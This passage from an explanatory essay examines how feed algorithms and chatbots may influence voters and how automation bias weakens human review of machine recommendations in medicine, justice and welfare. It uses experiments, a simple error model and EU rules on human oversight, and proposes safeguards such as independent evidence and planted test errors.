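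| Few voters, strong effect | 2% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

Opposing influence makes the most difference here, and it is normal in an election. *A New Survey Tackles the Question* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of 1,545 voters by a Republican-aligned group. In that survey, 30% said they saw more Democratic than Republican content on TikTok, and 13% said the opposite. On X and Truth Social, more people reported seeing mainly Republican content, and Facebook was nearly even. These are people's impressions, but they suggest that the platforms partly offset one another. A single company that slanted a popular chatbot could bring n close to 1 for its users, though not for everything else they read.

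The value of s is the least certain, and an experiment on opinions is not enough to estimate it. The covert chatbot experiment changed support for a basic income by about 1 point, with a range that included zero. A voter who changes her mind about basic income may still vote for the same party, because she cares more about taxes or because the candidates agree on the issue. If one in ten people who changed their view also changed their vote, s would be 0.1 and the margin would move by 0.04 points. Nobody has measured that fraction. An experiment on opinions can also understate the effect, since a message can change turnout without changing any opinion, as Facebook's election-day experiment did.

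### What comparisons between individuals miss

All of these calculations assume a fixed set of messages. The communication scholar David Clementson argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026) that ranking also changes which messages exist. Ranking gives some posts more attention, their writers learn what spreads, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone.

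As Narayanan pointed out, experiments on individual users miss this kind of adaptation. Suppose 10% of the political posts on a platform are attacks, and the algorithm raises their share to 20% of what its users see. Politicians notice and write more of them, until attacks make up 30% of all posts and 40% of the algorithmic feed. Researchers who then move some users to a chronological feed will find a difference of 10 percentage points, the same as at the start. But both groups now see 20 points more attacks than before, and the experiment cannot measure the effect of that increase.

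Facebook's ranking change of January 2018 is the best-documented example. To encourage "meaningful social interactions", the company gave more weight to comments and reshares. Shaw, who used the change to study how people engage with news, notes that it favoured reshares from people close to the user. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents about the results. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook that the new algorithm had caused the negative share of the party's posts to rise from 50% to 80%. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was spreading furthest, which gave its staff a reason to make more.

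This is good evidence that professionals noticed the change and responded to it. It is weaker evidence of how much the algorithm contributed, because a party that runs a nasty campaign has a reason to blame Facebook. The documents also do not show how many other parties did the same or whether voters responded.

Comparing counties does not fully solve the problem. If Trump's tweets led television networks to cover him more, viewers in every county saw that coverage, including those in counties with few Twitter users. Fujiwara and colleagues say their method cannot capture such a national effect. A platform could capture more of the effect by changing the ranking for everyone in randomly chosen regions, including local politicians and newspapers, and tracking what they posted for a year or more. This would still miss changes in what national politicians post, because they write for regions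 with and without the new ranking.

If every party adapts by attacking its opponents more, the margin could stay the same while voters choose between angrier campaigns and know less about what the candidates would do in office.

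## Experiments on people who check machine recommendations

Doctors, judges and officials often have to accept or reject a machine's recommendation about a particular case. This is easier to study than voting because many of these cases have a correct answer, so researchers can plant a wrong recommendation and count how many people follow it. In such experiments, even experienced professionals accept many wrong recommendations. They also reject correct ones, which can lower their accuracy more than catching the machine's mistakes raises it.

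### False alarms and missed problems

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In the 1990s, psychologists used flight simulators to measure how often people miss events that a computer fails to report and how often they follow its incorrect advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer that prompted them to act and was usually right. When the computer failed to announce an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When its prompts contradicted the gauges, they followed the prompts about 65% of the time. In an earlier study, airline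 pilots received a false automated warning of an engine fire and shut the engine down. Many of them later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes both errors to how people allocate attention. If a warning system is nearly always right, a busy pilot has good reason to look elsewhere, and she will then miss the rare failure.

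Such errors also happen outside simulators. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Radiologists and wrong readings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

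| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test the radiologists without suggestions. Some of the gap may therefore come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without AI. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it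 stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers may be partly luck.

Errors of omission can be just as serious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%. They also spent less time looking at these cases, which supports the explanation based on attention.

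People may also defer to bad advice no matter who gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

### Risk scores and stereotypes

Some American judges see a risk score generated by software when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict defendants' risk. Workers who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. The score also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

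In 2021 Green and Chen asked 2,140 people to make predictions and decisions. Some decided whether to detain defendants before trial, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Seeing risk scores made their predictions more accurate but also changed how much weight they gave to risk when deciding. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they approved by 8.3%. Checking only the scores' accuracy would not reveal this effect. However, the participants were members of the public, and experienced judges may have firmer views about how much risk to accept.

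Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for another problem, selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the Netherlands, they showed people predictions of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted the predictions. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. But they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

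Those participants were ordinary citizens. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The repeat took place shortly after a national scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on discriminatory software, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The scandal may have made the civil servants unusually alert to discrimination, so the result does not show how officials behave at other times.

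### Doctors who consult language models

A language model can also give fluent reasons for its recommendation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

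Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given altered ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those fell by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors would do better without a model that makes such errors. The error rate was also very high, with altered recommendations in half the cases that the second group saw.

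*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied CORA, a system that made its own mistakes. CORA searches medical guidelines and textbooks and cites passages to support its answers. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. For each question, they gave their own answer, saw CORA's answer and judged whether each cited passage supported it, then kept or changed their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

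The citations made a large difference to whether doctors changed their minds:

| Situation | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 92.0% | 34.8% |

Passages that seemed relevant often persuaded doctors here to accept wrong answers, although citations should help them catch errors. The figures in the second row come from only 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have called a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them. Researchers would have to assign good and bad citations at random to tell whether the citation or the answer persuaded the doctors.

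### When a person and an AI do better together

Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Its help made the doctors more accurate, but they would have scored higher still by always accepting its answer.

This pattern is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The table gives the effects in standard deviations:

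| People with AI compared with | Effect |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, creating content | +0.19, not significant |
| The better of the two alone, when people were more accurate than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, when the AI was more accurate than people | −0.54 |

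Some simple arithmetic helps to explain the last two rows. Suppose an AI is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors, but also replaces a share *d* of its right answers with wrong ones. Their combined accuracy is

a + (1 − a)c − ad

The reviewer improves on the AI only if (1 − a)c is larger than ad, where a is the share of cases the AI gets right, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and d is the share of its right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. If the AI is right 60% of the time, c must be more than 1.5 times d. If it is right 90% of the time, c must be more than nine times d, because the AI gives nine right answers for every wrong one. In the study of skin conditions, the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong (c ≈ 34%) and a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 in which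 it was right (d ≈ 10%), so they made 36 more errors than CORA did.

Reviewers also need to know when to trust the machine, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at judging when to do so. They cite experiments that used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%.

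The type of task may matter because it affects how people share the work with an AI. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, so one judgement had to override the other. When people write or draw with an AI, they can leave the routine parts to it and concentrate on the rest.

Most of these experiments predate modern chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and obtained 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, the new figures are close to the old ones, even though the two sets of studies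 hardly overlap.

One exception is *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, GPT-4o answered 71%, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People also did significantly better than on their own when they worked with a much weaker model, which scored 39% alone. Copying that model's answers would have lowered their scores.

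### Good advice that people reject

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named the opposite problem "algorithm aversion". People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human, than people who had not watched it. In a later study, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

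Professionals can also underuse good advice. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions about chest X-rays. The predictions did not improve diagnoses on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight compared with their own readings. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites this work for the finding that people discount AI when it is right.

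The same group of people can both reject correct recommendations and accept wrong ones. The doctors using CORA adopted its right answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and kept their own right answer in 64.6% of the cases where CORA was wrong. Telling them to trust it less would probably have raised the second figure and lowered the first.

### Biases that outlast the machine

People who have used a biased system may keep its bias after the system is removed. In experiments published in 2023, the psychologists Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute asked people to classify images of tissue samples for an invented disease. Some of them had help from an AI that consistently made the same kind of mistake. When they later classified images without it, they still made that mistake more often than people who had never had its help. The task was new to the participants, so they may have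 learned the wrong rule from the AI. An experienced pathologist is less likely to do that.

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot found that an AI can also amplify a small human bias and make the people who use it more biased. They asked people whether groups of faces looked happier or sadder on average, and about 53% of the answers were "sadder". An AI trained on those answers classified the groups as "sadder" 65% of the time. New participants then judged each group before seeing the AI's answer, and over time the share of their initial answers that were "sadder" rose to about 56%. An AI without the bias could improve people's judgements instead.

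Habitual reliance may also make people less alert to errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Spatola (2026) reports that systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

### Asking for a judgement first

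A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the machine's has at least formed an independent view. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this kind of procedure, called a cognitive forcing function, reduced over-reliance. But it does not fully protect against it. The doctors in the CORA study always answered first, yet they abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first, and their first answers gradually shifted under the AI's influence.

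In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's diagnosis of fictional patients either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The 3.0-point difference could be due to chance (range −1.7 to 7.6). Both groups did better than doctors with only conventional resources, who scored 75%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

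The researchers had not planted errors, so the trial does not show which order is better for catching them. But the AI seems to have copied from the doctors, which is a problem if it is meant to give a second opinion. When doctors entered their own three diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions would have to hide each from the other until both are complete.

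### Explanations, training and time

Explanations often fail to help people spot errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For example, a highlighted route through a maze is quick to check, but a radiologist shown a coloured patch on an X-ray must still decide what it means.

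Training did not prevent errors in the Pakistani trial, but the trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether training reduced them. The errors are a reason to doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, awareness is all that the EU's AI Act asks for when it names this bias.

More time may reduce the size of the errors people make when they follow wrong AI advice, but not how often they follow it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts who examined pathology images reversed a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29. The 560 assessments include some in which the AI was right, so the experts must have given in to more than 7% of the wrong advice. Time pressure did not change how often they gave in,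 but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra work. An employer could therefore weaken a review without shortening it, for instance by requiring a written justification only from reviewers who disagree with the machine.

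Showing reviewers which answers need attention has produced the most promising result. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating based on the average of three other language models' assessments. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9).

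The trial does not show which of these signals helped. The traffic light depends on the other models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT. They can probably catch planted errors more easily than errors that come from similar training data. If all the models share an error, a green light might make the doctor less likely to look for it.

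## Whether a human in the loop can protect a decision

A second AI model can catch a chatbot's mistakes only if it does not make the same ones, and the same is true of a human reviewer. This is the basis of an argument that a human in the loop gives less protection than it seems to if the machine has already influenced her. The argument has four steps:

1. A check prevents an error only if the reviewer judges that case differently from the machine.
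2. To judge it differently, she needs evidence, options or goals that the machine did not determine.
3. A system that selects her evidence, frames her options or changes what she wants makes her more likely to share its errors.
4. Her approval is then weak evidence that a decision is good, because she would probably have approved a bad one too.

A reviewer can catch a machine's mistakes even if she is less accurate than the machine. Suppose the machine is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and she is right in 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in only 2% of cases. The machine alone is wrong in another 8%, and in those cases her disagreement gives someone a reason to look again. If she instead makes every mistake the machine makes, both are wrong in 10% of cases and her review catches none of the machine's mistakes.

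Suppose an official checks software's recommendations to stop people's welfare benefits. The software's summary of a file might leave out a letter that explains a change in income. The software might let her stop or reduce the payments but give her no way to ask the family for a missing document. And if her screen shows a running total of fraud prevented, she may come to care more about catching fraud than about avoiding cutting off a family by mistake. Even if she then read the whole file, she might approve a decision she would once have rejected.

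The experiments on doctors and radiologists support the third step for recommendations, since wrong recommendations made their judgements less accurate. There is less evidence that software changes reviewers' goals, although risk scores did make people more cautious about approving loans.

### A thousand decisions

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations about benefits and 100 are wrong. An official who examines every case and catches 70% of the errors misses 30. If she has time for only a fifth of the cases, chosen at random, she will see about 20 errors and catch about 14, so she will miss about 86. If she examines every case but half the errors don't show in the software's summaries, she will catch only 35 and miss 65. With both problems, she will catch about 7 and miss about 93.

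errors left = E × (1 − x × v × c)

Here E is the number of machine errors, x is the share of cases she examines, v is the share of errors visible in her evidence and c is the share of visible errors she catches. The last column of the table assumes that she never rejects a correct recommendation.

| Review | Errors caught | Errors left | Chance that an unchanged recommendation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
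| None | 0 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Every case | 70 | 30 | 96.8% |
| A fifth of cases | 14 | 86 | 91.3% |
| Every case, with half the errors hidden | 35 | 65 | 93.3% |
| A fifth of cases, with half the errors hidden | 7 | 93 | 90.6% |

In the last row, her review hardly changes how much anyone should trust a recommendation. Better training would not help much, because 90 errors would remain even if she caught every visible one. She would also undo the benefit of her review if she wrongly changed 7 (about 4%) of the 180 correct recommendations she examined.

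### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

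A company cannot avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on everything. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, regulators expect a reviewer to have the authority to reverse the decision and enough knowledge to assess all the relevant information. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The ruling fits the independence argument because a machine can effectively decide a case before a person sees it.

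The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including to Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change to that article. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that final negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament agreed its own position. The original Article 22 therefore still applies.

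*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

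These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, so Article 14 is not yet binding as of December 2026.

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Since 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 14, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
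| AI Act Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company could therefore buy a hiring tool in mid-2027 and use it for years without complying with Article 14.

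Article 14 does more to ensure that a reviewer can intervene than to ensure that she knows when she should. It does not set a minimum share of errors that she must catch or require evidence from outside the system. The official in the example could understand the software, know about automation bias and have a working stop button, and still miss the errors that the software's summaries hide.

### When oversight makes bad software acceptable

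Human oversight can do harm if it leads a government to adopt software it would otherwise reject. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. He concluded that most research contradicts the policies' central assumption that people can reliably do the required checking. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and software companies shift responsibility to junior staff.

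The example with 1,000 decisions illustrates his point. Suppose a government would reject software that makes 100 errors, but accepts it because an official will check the results. If her review leaves 93 errors, the government has accepted nearly all the errors it wanted to avoid. However, if officials working without the software would have made 150 errors, the software would reduce errors even without review. Whether to use it therefore depends on how many errors officials would make without it, as well as how many the reviewer catches.

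Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that any human checks will work. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Green argues that an agency should not use an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person checking it. He does not want governments to ban algorithms altogether or abandon human oversight.

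The reviewer may also take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technology from blame as a car's crumple zone protects the driver from the force of a crash.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure drivers paid attention. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. She was at fault, but Uber had also given her a task that people do badly, which was to watch a machine for hours in case she suddenly had to take over.

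### Conditions for effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published guidance on these problems in September 2025. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four conditions from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues:

- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
- She has the information she needs to understand and evaluate its decisions.
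- She has the authority to override it when appropriate.
- Her intentions fit the role, so she is trying to prevent unfair or harmful decisions.

The guidance describes several cases in which reviewers had formal power but could not or did not use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the group, but they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from many welfare recipients, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices. Their performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many sent notices without properly reviewing them.

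A reviewer can also make the same errors as a machine without being influenced by it. The EDPS cites a European Commission experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from software designed to be fair than from software that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If an employer sets both the software's goal and the reviewer's targets, the software and the reviewer are likely to make the same mistakes, even if the reviewer works from her own evidence.

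The condition about information also needs to cover its source. A detailed summary, a confidence score and an explanation can make an official seem well informed even though all three come from the system she is checking. The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organization should treat the system as if it were deciding on its own. This is a sensible default because the organization then has to show that its reviewers make a difference.

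### Voters as overseers

Voters oversee their governments more loosely. They cannot approve each decision, but they can remove a government whose decisions they dislike. Governments regulate the platforms and chatbots that inform voters, so those systems can influence the people who choose their regulators. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a feed rarely shows posts about data protection because few people click on them, a minister who neglects the subject is less likely to lose votes over it at the next election.

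Green's proposal reduces the dependence on machine-selected information but does not remove it. If the public has to approve a government algorithm, many people will still learn about it from a feed or a chatbot. But a public review lets journalists, opposition parties and people harmed by similar software present evidence that an official working alone would not have.

One advantage an electorate has over a single reviewer is that individual mistakes can cancel out. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter independently has a better than even chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority of a large group will almost always choose it. With 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

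This result depends on voters deciding independently. If a fifth of them instead copy one source and that source is wrong, the expected share of correct votes falls from 55% to 44%, and the majority will almost certainly be wrong. Real elections are less clear-cut, because voters disagree about which option is better and few simply copy one source. But the calculation shows why a mistake that many voters share is worse than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

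The AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. A feed designed to earn clicks probably does not qualify, because it is not intended to influence votes. Even if a system did qualify, its overseers would work for the organization using it, and the voters it influenced would have no say in how it was overseen.

### Objections to the argument

Sceptics can reply that voters seem fairly independent in practice, since most experiments have found small political effects. In Condorcet's example, lowering each voter's chance of being right from 55% to 54% would leave the majority right almost as often. Voters also have evidence not selected by any platform, such as their rent or how long they wait to see a doctor. This may be why the spread of mobile internet did not change people's confidence in the local police.

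This is a good reply to the claim that feeds have taken over voters' judgement. It is weaker for an obscure ballot measure, where a voter may have no experience or party label to guide her. It hardly applies to professional reviewers. A radiologist sees a recommendation about one image and decides within minutes, and in the experiments wrong recommendations made radiologists much less accurate. The independence argument is therefore much better supported for people who check individual decisions than for voters.

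Another objection is that human judgement has never been free of influence. Doctors learn from textbooks and senior colleagues, and voters have long relied on newspapers, churches and friends. If influence made human review of decisions worthless, such review would never have worked.

But the argument only requires that a reviewer's mistakes differ from the machine's, not that she be free of all influence. A doctor's training influences her heavily, but it also lets her notice a wrong diagnosis. The objection does show that the problem is older than algorithms, since an official who relied on a biased police report had it too. Software can make it worse by giving thousands of reviewers the same blind spot, so that a second opinion from another hospital repeats the mistake. An error in a standard textbook could do the same, though a doctor does not usually consult a textbook about every patient.

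A third reply is that oversight can be designed well. Airport security is an encouraging example because screeners also look for rare problems among mostly harmless images. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends similar methods for people who oversee automated decisions. Better design could remove much of the weakness described in the independence argument, but most of the following safeguards take time or money, and Article 14 does not specifically require them.

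### Safeguards beyond approval

In the example, giving the official independent information would help more than giving her more time with the same summaries. If she could see all the evidence in every case, the remaining errors would fall from 65 to 30. To get that evidence, she might need to open the original file or telephone the family. Complaints and appeals also help, because they bring in evidence from people who know their own circumstances. But reading every file uses up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

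A second reviewer helps much less if both see the same filtered evidence. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together miss only 9 out of 100. If the software hides half the errors from both, they would miss about 55. Requiring two people to confirm a facial recognition match has the same weakness if both look at the same blurred photograph.

An agency that can't examine every case can choose the riskiest ones. Suppose the 20% of cases that the official examines contain 60 of the 100 errors instead of 20. With complete evidence, she catches 42 and leaves 58. But if the software chooses cases by its own confidence, nobody will look at the errors it is confident about, so she should also examine some cases chosen at random. And if the review comes after the decisions, as it often does with samples, a family may lose its benefits before anyone notices the mistake.

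If a reviewer records her own judgement before she sees the machine's, the organization knows what she thought without it. This takes longer, so it is impractical in an emergency, and it does not help if software has already filtered the file. It also works only while she still has the skill to judge the case alone. The World Economic Forum article argues that reviewers lose this skill as machines take over the work that maintained it. It recommends regular practice without the system, much as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. The article gives little direct evidence of how fast skills decline, but even if they decline slowly, practice would produce independent judgements to compare with the machine's.

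Planted errors, like the fictional weapons at airports, keep reviewers alert and measure what share of mistakes they catch. Suppose the official examines 200 randomly chosen cases and corrects 14. If she catches 70% of planted errors, there were probably about 20 errors in her sample, which suggests about 100 in all 1,000 cases.

The method can also mislead if the software's summaries hide half of the real errors but none of the planted ones. She will then correct only 7 real errors but still appear to catch 70%, so her manager will estimate that there are 50 errors when there are 100. The test therefore needs to include the kinds of errors the system hides, and someone has to find examples without relying on the system. The agency must also remove every planted error before it affects a real person.

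Outside auditors could do some of that work. An external audit of VioGén, software that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not prove they relied on it too much. In the example, a perfect reviewer would accept 90% of the recommendations, one who caught 70% of the errors would accept 93%, and one who caught only 7% would accept 99.3%. To tell such reviewers apart, an auditor needs to know which recommendations were wrong and which ones officers rejected.

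Auditors can lose their independence too. According to the World Economic Forum article, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organizations it regulates. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be biased or mistaken. Overseers would serve limited terms and decide in groups, agencies would publish tests of how well their oversight works, and people could challenge the results in court.

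One way to protect voters is to let them choose how a platform ranks the posts they see. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that is not based on profiling the user. This gives people more control, but there is only weak evidence that it makes them more independent. In the X experiment, switching off the algorithmic feed did not detectably change people's opinions, and on Facebook the chronological feed contained more posts from untrustworthy sources.

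Limiting what a system may optimize would address the cause of the problem, so people would not have to resist an influence they may not notice. A welfare agency could refuse software trained to maximize money recovered. A regulator could forbid platforms from rewarding their software for changing users in ways that make them click more later. Companies might object, since penalizing preference shifts reduced user engagement in simulations of a far-sighted system.

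Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. An ordinary feed probably falls outside the ban, because its influence is mostly a by-product of predicting clicks and the harm to any one user is hard to prove.

A rule about the software's stated goal would not be enough either, because even systems that optimize only for short-term results can change their users. A regulator would need to measure the effects directly. For example, it could require a platform to keep a random group of new users off the algorithmic feed, then compare their opinions with everyone else's over several years.
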